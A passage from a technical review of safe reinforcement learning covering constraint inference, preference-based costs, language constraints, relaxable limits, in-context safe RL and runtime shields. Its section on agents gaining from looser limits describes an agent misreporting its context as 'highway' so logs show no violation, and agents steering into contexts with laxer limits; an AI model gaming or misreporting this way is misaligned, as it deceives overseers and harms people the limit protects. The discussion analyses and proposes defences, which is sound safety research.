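An expert's behaviour shows where a limit is only if the limit binds. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses complementary slackness, a standard optimisation condition under which the limit's multiplier times the unused part of the limit is zero at an optimum. If the expert stays strictly inside the limit, the multiplier is zero and the limit has no effect on the expert's choices.

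Suppose an expert drives in the earlier example with limits of 15 on the highway and 5 on the school street. An observer who knows the reward sees a cost of 5 on the school street, where a higher cost would still raise the reward steeply. The observer can conclude that a limit of 5 constrains the expert there. On the highway, the observer sees a cost of 10, where the reward peaks, and any limit of 10 or more would produce the same driving.

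This matters when someone reuses the rule with a different reward. If a courier firm's highway reward is 40c − c², its car would choose a cost of 20 if there were no limit. A method that found no highway limit would therefore let the car exceed the true limit of 15 by 5. A method that treated the expert's cost of 10 as the limit would give up 75 of reward unnecessarily. Deleting rules that the agent rarely breaks, as Baert and colleagues do, carries the same risk, because a real rule that is slack under one reward may bind under another.

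Zhang and colleagues extract more information from the limits that do affect the expert's behavior. Their program learns a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. If the changed actions earn more reward than the originals, the program treats this as evidence of a constraint, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen them. The proof requires a perfectly optimal expert and exact predictions, so in practice a higher reward is useful evidence of a constraint but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

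In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Two earlier methods scored 0.43 and 0.38, although they also received data that could include violations. When Zhang and colleagues knew the form of the constraint and had to find only the boundary, they estimated −2.98 on one running robot, where the true value was −3.0. On another, they estimated −2.05 instead of −3.0, probably because its demonstrations were further from optimal. That error was on the safe side because it forbade more space than necessary. On the same robot, an earlier method put the boundary at −3.99, almost one unit inside the forbidden area.

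All of this assumes a known reward. The survey by Liu and colleagues explains that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as given. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the converse problem, where a constraint makes the reward harder to identify. In its example, an agent has two actions and may choose the first at most three-quarters of the time. Any reward that favours the first action strongly enough leads the agent to choose it exactly three-quarters of the time, so the behaviour doesn't show how strongly the reward favours it.

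Better-chosen demonstrations can help locate the limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a statistical model of the unknown constraint, samples several plausible constraints from it, and uses them to find demonstrations that would be informative. But if the true limit would not restrict the expert under any reward they might have, no demonstration will locate it.

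### Comparisons and safety labels

People can often say which of two drives was safer even if they couldn't drive well themselves or name a limit. Li and colleagues learn constraints from such comparisons in their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). Annotators compare pairs of episodes and also label each episode safe or unsafe. A network then learns a cost Ĉ for each episode, starting from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

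P(A is safer than B) = σ(Ĉ(B) − Ĉ(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If Ĉ(A) = 1 and Ĉ(B) = 3, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.88. Adding 100 to both costs doesn't change this probability, so comparisons alone can't determine the limit. PbCRL determines it using the safety labels, treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. Safe episodes should therefore have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs.

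A model can rank and label every episode correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the limit on the average safety cost is 20, and three episodes in four have a cost of 10 while the fourth has a cost of 70. The average is 25, which violates the limit. A model that assigns −1 to each safe episode and +1 to the unsafe one ranks and labels them all correctly, but its average is −0.5, so training would accept the policy. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs are often skewed like this, because one collision tends to lead to others.

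Their remedy is a "dead zone", in which the training loss pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above some δ > 0 instead of just above 0. If this raises the unsafe episode's cost in the example to +4, the average becomes +0.25 and training rejects the policy. This makes δ a hidden safety setting, since a larger δ has much the same effect as a stricter limit.

With δ starting at 1, PbCRL came close to the true limits in Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, while a standard Bradley–Terry model exceeded them:

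| Task | True limit | Cost with PbCRL | Cost with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

The test that favoured δ = 1 compared learned costs with true costs, which a designer with only human labels would not have. Later in training, PbCRL adjusts δ until the share of episodes it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that annotators label unsafe. It also assumes that annotators make no mistakes and never contradict themselves, which is a strong assumption for a method meant for subjective judgements.

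To learn a rule for many contexts, the designer could show the context to both the annotators and the network. The labels would then reflect what people tolerate in each context, without anyone writing down d(x).

### Cost and limit come as a pair

A learned constraint of this kind doesn't contain a separate limit, and no amount of data about which policies are acceptable can recover one. For any positive k,

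J_C(π) ≤ d and k·J_C(π) ≤ k·d

permit exactly the same policies. On the school street, a limit of 5 contacts is the same constraint as a limit of 15 in which each contact counts as 3. An observer can't tell whether the community considers a contact there three times as bad or allows a third as many. In Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the object to recover is accordingly a set of feasible constraints.

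With a single context, multiplying the cost and its limit by the same factor k affects only training. If k is 10, λ moves ten times as far at each update and each unit of λ adds ten times as much penalty, so the penalty adjusts 100 times as fast for the same step size.

The value of k may differ between contexts, which matters when training averages over them. If the learned highway constraint is c − 15 ≤ 0, the school-street constraint could be learned as either c − 5 ≤ 0 or 3c − 15 ≤ 0. With a single multiplier, these give the school-street costs of 15 and 8 found earlier for raw and rescaled costs, so the result depends on a scale that the data could not determine. Using a separate multiplier for each context avoids this.

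### Rules written in words

Written instructions are easier to collect than demonstrations, and people without technical training can write them. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected more than 3,000 instructions from online workers, such as a warning that an agent may walk on lava at most five times. One network uses an instruction to mark the dangerous squares in view, and another predicts the numerical limit. The policy receives both outputs and a count of how far past the limit it has gone.

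Agents trained this way followed unseen instructions on new tasks with fewer violations than agents that received the text directly. But the researchers gave workers the numerical limit first and asked them to put it into words, so the network only had to recover a limit that someone had already chosen. An instruction such as "Take extra care near the school" gives the network no number to recover.

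*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) handles instructions about whole episodes, including ones that depend on the order of events. Its Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) uses one network to summarise the episode so far and another to summarise the instruction. Training makes the two summaries similar when the episode violates the instruction and dissimilar otherwise. During use, a similarity above a set threshold counts as a violation and produces a cost of 1.

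TTCT gives small costs to steps that bring the agent closer to a violation. If the instruction forbids touching lava after grass, stepping on the grass can already have a cost. An ordinary cost function gives no signal until the agent reaches the lava.

This probably explains why, in a grid world and a robot navigation task, agents trained with TTCT's predicted costs violated their instructions less often than agents trained with the true cost, by up to a factor of four. Without the small early costs, the agents trained with TTCT did about as well as those trained with the true cost. TTCT also worked without retraining in a grid world with different hazards, where agents trained on its predictions violated their instructions about as often as agents trained on the true cost.

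An instruction such as "touch lava at most three times" already limits the number of touches. TTCT also needs a limit on the probability of breaking the instruction, which Dong and colleagues write as a function of the text. The text doesn't specify that limit, though, and an instruction about lava in a game could have the same grammar as one about a patient's medication but need a very different tolerance.

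In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) test an agent, SAIL-CaRL, that crosses a 5×5 grid described in text. The grid has one dangerous cell at first, and a second appears later. SAIL-CaRL learns which moves are dangerous from examples of safe and unsafe paths. A comparison agent uses a hand-coded constraint that the researchers update as soon as the second cell appears. Some versions use DistilBERT, a small language model.

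| Agent | Violations per episode, before | Violations per episode, after | Safe success, before | Safe success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.76 | 2.59 | 16% | 19% |
| Hand-coded constraint | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% | 21% |
| SAIL-CaRL | 0.83 | 1.52 | 21% | 23% |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% | 90% |
| DistilBERT, SAIL-CaRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% | 20% |

SAIL-CaRL's small advantage over the hand-coded constraint is well within the spread between the ten trials. A hand-coded rule looks far more useful than SAIL-CaRL's language-model version, which never entered a dangerous cell but reached the goal safely in only a fifth of episodes.

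The experiment is also limited evidence about changing contexts. After the change, SAIL-CaRL received new examples that reflected the second dangerous cell, so the test measures relearning. And the agent had no cost limit, only a fixed penalty of 0.5 per unit of predicted danger.

### Loosening a limit at a price

Sometimes a designer has a rough limit but doesn't know whether any policy can meet it, or how much reward it would sacrifice. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let training adjust the limit. The idea comes from supervised learning, where *Resilient Constrained Learning* introduced it. The designer supplies a starting limit d₀ and a price h(u) for loosening it by u. Training then solves

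maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d₀ + u

At the solution, loosening the limit slightly would increase the reward and the penalty for loosening by the same amount. The reward gained per unit of loosening is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which training already computes. The algorithm therefore adds one update to the usual loop, which raises u when λ exceeds the marginal penalty h′(u) and lowers u when λ is below it.

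On the school street, the reward at safety cost c is 40c − c², and the starting limit is 5. At a limit of 5 + u, the marginal reward is 30 − 2u. If loosening the limit by u carries a penalty of αu², the marginal penalty is 2αu, and setting it equal to the marginal reward gives u = 15/(1 + α). The limit then settles at 8 when α = 4 and at 12.5 when α = 1. The limit therefore loosens on the street where it restricted reward the most, while the highway limit stays at 15 because extra safety cost brings no reward there.

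The limit also depends on things unrelated to safety. If fares double, the reward doubles too, and with α = 4 the school-street limit rises from 8 to 10, even though the children are just as vulnerable as before.

With the penalty αu², the starting limit always loosens if it binds, because the penalty's slope is zero at u = 0 and the first bit of loosening adds almost nothing to it. With a penalty of βu, the limit stays at 5 as long as β is at least 30, the marginal reward there. But this amounts to capping the multiplier at β, so the limit still loosens if the marginal reward rises above β.

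A limit that can be relaxed in this way is a penalty on excess cost. The size of the penalty determines how much harm the policy causes, and its weight α is as hard to justify to a regulator as the penalty weights that limits were supposed to replace. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which applies the same technique to prediction errors, describes the starting levels as becoming a soft constraint. To keep a real safety limit, the designer needs to cap u at a value that doesn't depend on reward.

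Relaxation makes more sense when requirements conflict. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and as much time as possible in a third. They deliberately set minimums that no policy could meet. An ordinary constrained method neglected the third area entirely, while the resilient method lowered the minimums and covered all three. Raising the penalty for lowering the minimums made the method lower them less, so the penalty was a way to decide how to trade the minimums against time in the third area.

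### When the agent gains from a looser limit

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The law applies to the cost function, to a learned limit d(x), and to the label that identifies the context.

A cost function that measures harm well may stop doing so once an agent trains against it. If each step inside a hazard zone costs 1, crossing at twice the speed halves the cost even if it doubles the danger, so a strict limit encourages speeding. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a cleaning task in which the measured reward and the true objective differ by design. It derives an identity by which a hard cap on cost guarantees a minimum level of true performance. The guarantee requires a cost signal that tracks the gap between the measured reward and the true objective,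 and an agent can exploit a poor cost signal too.

A learned d(x) has errors, and an agent that can choose its context will favour those where the limit is set too high. Suppose ten routes should all have a limit of 5, and the rule's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. If the agent always takes the route with the highest estimate, its limit averages about 8.1. Reward-model overoptimisation in language models works in much the same way.

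The agent may have the most incentive to manipulate the context label. In the driving example, suppose the car reports its own road type and learns to report "highway" everywhere. Without a binding limit, it incurs a cost of 10 on the highway and 20 on the school street. If half its trips are on each, the average cost of trips labelled "highway" is 15, exactly the highway limit. The log contains no violation in any context, even though the car drives past the school as if it had no limit. Its mean reward rises from 137.5 to 250.

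If the agent can affect the context, the term λ(x)d(x) in the Lagrangian rewards it for reaching a context with a higher limit. Otherwise, the term is the same for every policy and has no effect on training. Removing the term doesn't eliminate the incentive, because the penalty λ(x) on each unit of cost also tends to be lower where the limit is higher.

An agent can also change the actual context. One instruction in Yang and colleagues' collection is "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", which gives an agent that needs to cross water a reason to avoid grass. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably intended that. But a delivery robot with a looser limit in emergencies would gain from delaying a routine delivery until it became an emergency, and one with a looser limit in empty corridors would gain from driving in a way that makes people leave. None of the experiments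 above measures how often trained agents do this.

One approach is to keep the rule fixed while the policy trains. Yang and colleagues train their text interpreter first, because training it together with the policy can lead to optimising for the wrong costs and limits, as they saw in their experiments. Dong and colleagues freeze the networks that compute cost and train separate copies to help the policy read the instruction. Even with a fixed rule, the agent can still learn to exploit errors already in it.

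A frozen rule can also go out of date. When Li and colleagues stopped updating their learned cost during policy training, the cost on the Goal task rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit of 20. So people should be able to correct the rule with new labels, but the policy's reward should not influence it.

Another option is to take the context from signals the agent can't influence, such as a map, a school timetable or a hospital's list of wards. A car's camera is less suitable as the only source because the car's own movements determine what it sees. When the agent legitimately affects the context, for example by choosing a route, the designer can let its actions tighten the limit immediately but require an outside signal to loosen it.

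If the signals are missing or disagree, the program can default to the strictest limit. Misreporting the context then gains nothing unless the other signals also match the false report. Defaulting to the strictest limit loses little reward where the reward curve is already fairly flat at that limit, as on the highway, but it can lose a lot where reward is still rising steeply. The agent also has to be able to meet the strict limit from whatever state it is in when the signal fails. A car at highway speed can't meet a school-street limit at once, so it needs a safe way to slow down first.

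## Recognising the context while the agent is running

An agent can look up some contexts, as when a car checks a map to see whether it is beside a school. It has to infer others from its own experience, and act before it has finished inferring them. A warehouse robot, for example, can't look up how slippery the floor is today or where there are obstacles that its sensors miss.

Suppose the robot, at normal speed, touches a shelf in 1% of steps on a dry floor and in 5% of steps on a slippery one, and initially considers the two floors equally likely. If the floor is slippery and contacts are the only evidence, it needs about 70 steps and three or four contacts to become 95% sure. A limit of 25 contacts per episode allows that. With a limit of 2, the robot almost always breaks the limit before it knows which floor it is on. It can slow down until it is sure, which lowers its reward, or it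 can look for harmless evidence, such as how far its wheels slip.

An agent can learn from experience which behaviour is safe, but not how much cost is acceptable, as in the example of the two hospital corridors. Most of the methods below therefore infer the hazards or the physics, and a person still supplies the limit or a rule for setting it.

### Policies that read their own history

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and then freezes its parameters. When the agent runs, the network receives the current state and a record of past states, actions, rewards and costs in the same task, including those from earlier episodes. The agent's behaviour changes as this record grows.

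Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost limit to this scheme. Their method, SCARED, maximises the expected total reward over K episodes, subject to

J_C(episode k) ≤ d for every k

A limit on the average over episodes would let the agent incur a high cost in the first episode, while it is finding the hazards, and offset it with lower costs in later episodes. The separate limits on each episode prevent this, at least in expectation.

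Normally each of these limits would need its own Lagrange multiplier. The designer would then have to fix the number of episodes before training, and the multipliers for late episodes would update less often, which made training unstable. SCARED has one multiplier λ for all the episodes. It penalises only the cost above the limit, so the policy maximises

Σ J_R(episode k) − λ Σ max(0, J_C(episode k) − d)

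and the worst episode determines how the multiplier changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · max over k of (J_C(episode k) − d))

If the limit is 20 and three episodes have expected costs of 30, 18 and 9, the average cost is 19, so an ordinary shared multiplier would fall. SCARED's multiplier instead rises by 10η, and the penalty applies only to the first episode.

Penalising only the excess also solves the delivery robot's problem at a limit of 25, where no value of λ in the ordinary penalty selects the best mixture of routes. Any λ above 0.1 now gives that mixture, because cost up to 25 carries no penalty and each unit beyond it adds more penalty than reward. Moeini and colleagues prove that the points where the procedure settles are the same as the solutions of the original problem, assuming that some policy meets every limit and that the duality gap is zero.

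The policy also receives the cost it may still incur in the current episode. This remaining amount starts at d. Training covers many values of d, so the user can choose one when the agent runs.

### Hazards at the centre, then at the edge

In the simplest test, the agent starts at the centre of a grid, for instance 9×9 squares with 25 obstacles. It sees only its own position, so it has to find the goal by reaching it and the obstacles by stepping on them. Each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1.

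During training, obstacles and goals cluster near the centre, with each square weighted by e^(−α × distance from the centre). During testing, the exponent is positive, so they cluster near the edge. With α = 0.5, a square next to the centre has about ten times the weight of a corner square in training, but only about a tenth of the corner square's weight in testing. Earlier tests of in-context learning usually held back some goal positions from the same area as the training goals, so an agent could handle them by interpolating between goals it had seen, whereas this test requires extrapolation.

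Moeini and colleagues repeated the test with two simulated robots that had no range sensors, and with two running tasks whose target speeds were new to the agent but within the training range. They tried 100 cost limits in each environment, from 1 to 10 in the grid, 10 to 50 for the robots and 0 to 5 for the running tasks.

In every environment, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the record grew. A higher limit led to more reward, and the cost of the worst episode followed the limit closely, with nearly all episodes within it. These results are averages over test tasks, so a single task could still have far exceeded the limit. SCARED performed poorly when the network's input was limited to a short record.

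The main baseline was a safe version of algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate the logged progress of another learning algorithm, here PPO-Lagrangian, with the aim of reproducing its improvement as well as its final behaviour. In the grid, this baseline did fairly well but adapted more slowly than SCARED, and raising the cost limit even lowered its reward. With the two robots, its reward improved but its cost did not fall, and on one running task its cost rose while its reward dropped.

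SCARED infers where the hazards are, but its record contains no information about whether 10 collisions are acceptable. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit may require domain knowledge or calibration. A hospital could run SCARED with a limit of 10 in one corridor and 2 in another, but its staff would have to set both limits.

### Updating the network for each task

Safe meta-learning adapts to a new task by changing the network's parameters. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the best-known version, trains the starting parameters so that a few gradient steps on a new task's data produce a good policy. The agent has to collect that data with the starting parameters, so its first episodes are only as safe as the unadapted policy.

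Several groups have added safety to this approach, and Moeini and colleagues summarise their work. Khattar and colleagues (2023) bound the loss of reward and the constraint violation, but only on average over tasks, so the violation on a single task can exceed the bound. Guan and colleagues (2024) use logged data to train an encoder that distinguishes tasks by their safety constraints. Xu and Zhu's (2025) method, SafeMeta, replaces the gradient steps with a single policy update that has an exact formula, and it comes with a safety guarantee that covers every stage of adaptation.

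SafeMeta did not keep its cost down in Moeini and colleagues' tests. On the running tasks, it earned more reward than MAML with a cost penalty, but its violations did not decline and its behaviour hardly changed with the limit. MAML did badly in all the tests. Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating parameters isn't enough without a record of earlier episodes. This is plausible for hidden obstacles, where the agent has to remember particular squares, but less convincing for meta-learning in general, because SCARED was designed for this kind of test and SafeMeta was not.

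### Checking actions against the remaining budget

A frozen policy that receives the remaining budget as an input may still choose an action that will exceed it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a filter to SCARED. Four critics estimate the future cost of each candidate action from the agent's record. If the highest estimate exceeds the remaining budget by u, the filter multiplies the action's weight by e^(−u). In continuous tasks, the filter compares eight actions sampled from the policy.

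For example, suppose the remaining budget is 5 and three sampled actions have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 8. Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent still picks an action that it expects to overspend about 29% of the time. The version that Kwon and colleagues ran is looser, because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With a factor of 1.25, the action with a predicted cost of 6 has no penalty at all, and the chance of choosing an overspending action rises to 54%. (The exact figures depend on the units in which the critics measure cost.)

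A stricter version rejects every action whose predicted cost is too high. It gave similar results in most environments, but on one running task it increased both reward and cost, probably because small prediction errors moved actions across the threshold.

The filter mostly lowered the average cost per episode:

| Task | SCARED alone | With the filter | Episodes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.66 | 0.87 | All |
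| Point robot | 4.0 | 2.99 | From the third |
| Car robot | 2.95 | 2.37 | From the second |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | All |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | All |

Reward rose by 46% in the grid and 31% for Ant but fell by 39% for HalfCheetah, where the filter's predictions were least accurate.

The last column of the table shows that in the first episodes with the point and car robots, the filter led to a higher safety cost than SCARED alone. In a separate test across many limits, the filter reduced the average cost over the whole run by only 2.1% for the point robot and 1.0% for the car, compared with 25% and 20% in the later episodes. The cost of early exploration seems to have offset most of the later reduction. Kwon and colleagues' objective permits this because it limits the average cost over all episodes, whereas SCARED's objective limits the cost of each episode.

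The average cost stayed within most of the limits they tried. The exceptions were mainly limits close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to cause a violation. Their proof bounds how far an episode can exceed its limit. The bound adds up three terms at every step, so it can be large for a long episode: the critics' error, the error in predicting the next state, and the extra cost of not choosing the lowest-cost action. In a related check on test runs, the critics' estimates were high enough on only 70% to 90% of steps.

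### Inferring the physics from harmless movement

An agent that can recognise a context without incurring safety cost avoids much of the early damage. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robots for which mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change between episodes. Any movement, even well away from obstacles, gives evidence about these quantities.

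Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that it learned beforehand:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s,a) + b₂g₂(s,a) + … + b_k g_k(s,a)

While the robot runs, the program fits the weights b to recent movements by least squares. The weights describe the current physics, and the policy receives them as an input.

When the robot comes near a hazard, a filter uses the same predictions. It samples several actions, predicts where each will lead, and accepts those that keep the robot further from the nearest hazard than the danger distance plus 2Γ. The margin Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, Γ is the 99th smallest error. If the danger distance is 0.20 and Γ is 0.03, an action with a predicted distance of 0.30 passes because the threshold is 0.26. If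 the physics becomes less familiar and Γ grows to 0.06, the threshold rises to 0.32 and the same action fails.

The program collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the margin. In a 1,000-step episode, the robot therefore runs without the calibrated protection for the first tenth, when it has the least information about the physics.

If the margin holds with probability 1 − δ at each step, and the filter finds no acceptable action in a fraction ε of steps, the long-run share of steps with a cost is at most

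δ + ε(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.02, the bound is 2% if an acceptable action always exists and 6.9% if there is none in one step out of twenty. The bound is little help in judging the filter's benefit in these experiments, because the underlying policy already had costs in only 0.6% to 2.5% of steps.

Kwon and colleagues tested the filter with different sample sizes, combining it with a training penalty on actions that have a high long-term cost. With ten sampled actions, the cost rate fell on four of eight tasks and rose on the other four. It fell from 2.23% to 1.84% for a car driving to goals and rose from 0.60% to 0.86% for a car pushing a box. Most changes were no larger than the variation between three training runs. All the agents had trained with a limit of zero, which none met.

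The case for adaptation is stronger under unfamiliar physics. The hidden quantities ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, but from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles. In these tests, the combined method balanced reward and cost better across the tasks than the competing methods did, even though they were given the true values of the hidden quantities and it had to infer them.

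### Recalculating the limit at every step

None of these filters changes how much cost is acceptable. The constraint projection safety shield (CPSS), which Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, designed for driving, does so at every step. It divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and multiplies the result by a context factor g:

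largest cost allowed now = g × (remaining budget) / (steps left)

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy proposes an action whose cost exceeds this threshold, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

With a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps and g = 1, the shield initially allows a cost of 0.025 per step. If the car has accumulated a cost of 20 after 500 steps, 5 remains for the last 500, so the threshold falls to 0.01 per step. In dense traffic, where g = 0.5, it falls further to 0.005.

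This rule does not suit the costs of 0 or 1 that are common in safety benchmarks. A cost of 1 exceeds the starting threshold of 0.025, so the shield initially blocks every costly action, and a limit of 25 works like a limit of zero. If the car incurs no cost for most of the episode, the threshold grows as the steps run out and reaches 1 when about 25 are left. The shield then lets the car use the whole budget in those last steps.

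Graded costs, such as Tomashevskiy's measure of closeness to other vehicles, work better, but the rule can still block a sensible manoeuvre. A merge that costs 0.2 per step for ten steps uses only 2 of the 25 units. An ordinary limit on the total cost would allow it, but the shield would block it early in the trip.

In return, the rule can protect each episode, not only the average. This works only if the safety cost of an action is known before the car takes it and every state has an action within the threshold. A car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop has no such action.

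Tomashevskiy's proof adds a third condition, that the thresholds over the whole episode sum to no more than the limit, but this condition isn't needed. The total cost stays within the limit of 25 because no step can use more than what is left of the budget. The condition also often fails. For example, in an episode without any cost, thresholds that start at 0.025 add up to about 187.

Tomashevskiy tested CPSS in four driving simulations, with traffic that ranged from steady to highly variable. The average collision rate was 0.7% with CPSS and 8.2% for the same policy without a shield. Tomashevskiy did not compare CPSS with a shield whose threshold stays fixed, so the reduction could come mostly from having a shield at all and not from adjusting it to the budget or the traffic.

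Some of the results for the merging task also look like copying errors, because different measures share the same leading digits. Under the most variable traffic, the unshielded policy has a collision rate of 0.0254 and a minimum distance of 25.41, while CPSS has a collision rate of 0.0198, a proximity risk of 0.0198 and a minimum distance of 19.80. Leaving this task out hardly changes the overall result, since the average collision rate on the other three fell from 7.2% to 0.5%.

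### Tightening before the context changes

A threshold that reacts to traffic may tighten too late. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds forecasts in a second method, LILAC+. LILAC+ describes the context by traffic density, how aggressively others drive, and sensor noise, and predicts the next contexts from how often each has followed another.

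LILAC+ then checks each action in three ways. It sets minimum gaps and maximum closing speeds according to the current and predicted context. It compares the speed at which the context will change with the fastest recent change that the system handled without resorting to its fallback, and tightens the rules if the coming change is faster. Finally, it sets a cost threshold much like the one in CPSS:

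threshold = (remaining budget / steps left) / (1 + αR + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, ρ is the predicted speed of change divided by the speed the system can handle, and α and β are weights the designer chooses. With 5 units left for 500 steps, α = β = 1, R = 0.5 and ρ = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

In the merging simulation under strong changes of context, the results were:

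| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints account for 98% of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations but lowered the reward by 8%. Slightly stricter fixed constraints might have achieved the same result, but the experiment did not test them.

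The experiment also leaves out most of the recognition problem. LILAC+ reads the current context from the simulator, so it has to forecast changes in context but not identify the current one. On a real road, it would have to estimate how aggressive other drivers are from their movements. Its safety argument relies on accurate estimates and forecasts, constraints that express the right safety requirements, and a threshold that divides the remaining budget sensibly. It also relies on a safe action always being available and on the context not changing too abruptly to predict.

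Both CPSS and LILAC+ use a handwritten rule that lowers the cost threshold in denser traffic. A designer could add school streets to such a rule, but the agent would still need a way to recognise them. In both methods, context can only lower the threshold, which limits the harm from an agent's incentive to misreport its context. An agent can still avoid the lower threshold by reporting light traffic when traffic is dense.

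### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well than skill

All these systems have to behave safely in contexts that were not in their training data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that this is harder than performing the task itself, even for a system that was perfectly safe on every training task. They say a small change in the task can require a large change in how to do it safely.

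The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the best controller can change as the task description changes. It is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output, here the best controller, and the change in its input, here the task description. Functions with a large Lipschitz constant are generally harder to learn from examples, because the right answer can change a lot between neighbouring examples.

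Their theorem covers linear systems, in which the next state is A times the current state plus B times the action plus a disturbance. The reward penalises deviations from zero, and the task determines which deviations matter most. An ordinary controller maximises the expected reward. A safe one, in this setting, maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Under certain assumptions,

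Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(ordinary)

‖A‖ and ‖B‖ measure how much the matrices A and B can stretch a vector, and R sets the penalty on large actions. The number α is at most 1 and depends on how the matrices are aligned.

In one dimension with B = R = α = 1, the factor is 1/(6A). For A = 0.05 it is 3.3, so the safe controller has to change at least 3.3 times as sharply with the task as the ordinary controller does. But a system with A = 0.05 loses 95% of any deviation in one step without control, so the ordinary controller hardly needs to vary with the task. For A above one-sixth, the factor is less than 1 and the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. Above about 0.26, the theorem doesn't apply. The evidence for less stable systems comes from simulations, where Slutzky and colleagues always estimated a larger Lipschitz constant for the safe controller.

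They also trained networks to imitate safe and unsafe teachers, and measured how far the networks' actions were from the teachers'. In one experiment, a simulated drone flew to different targets. In another, a small language model learned to handle customer records by imitating a larger model with or without safety instructions.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
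|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids marked zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The errors can be compared only within a setting. On new targets, the drone's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with an unsafe one. The language model's error was about 50% larger with a safe teacher. These figures measure imitation, not how often the drone entered a forbidden zone or the language model mishandled a record.

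The result applies most directly to safe algorithm distillation, which also learns by imitation. In Moeini and colleagues' tests, this method did badly on most of the unfamiliar tasks. That fits the theory, but the tests also showed that the method depends heavily on how much logged data it has.

The theorem applies less directly to SCARED, which learns from reward and cost instead of a teacher and continues to receive feedback in the new task. An agent that steps on an obstacle can avoid that square next time, even if training gave it the wrong expectation. Feedback can make up for poor generalisation, but only after the agent has incurred some cost, so it helps least where the limit is close to zero. The theorem also varies the reward while keeping the cost limit and the physics fixed, so it doesn't show that policies generalise badly to new limits.

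A separate filter can avoid part of the problem, depending on what it has to learn to predict. Adaptive shielding predicts where the robot will be after the next step, which depends on the physics but not on where the robot is going. The Q-barrier has to predict the cost of the rest of the episode, which depends on the hidden layout and the route the agent will take, so much the same difficulty applies to its critics as to the policy they check.

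Context-dependent limits could make that difficulty worse. If the limit drops from 15 to 5 at the start of a school zone, the safe speed changes abruptly over a few metres of road. A network that learns the limit from examples on either side will tend to smooth out the drop, so the car will enter the zone too fast. Supplying the boundary from a map gives the network a signal that changes as abruptly as the limit does.

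## Keeping violations low while limits and policies are being learned

An agent training in a simulator can break its safety limit thousands of times without harming anyone, but an agent that keeps learning on real streets or in hospital wards can't. It may also have to learn what the limit is. Researchers have proved several kinds of safety guarantee for this situation.

### What "learned safely" can mean

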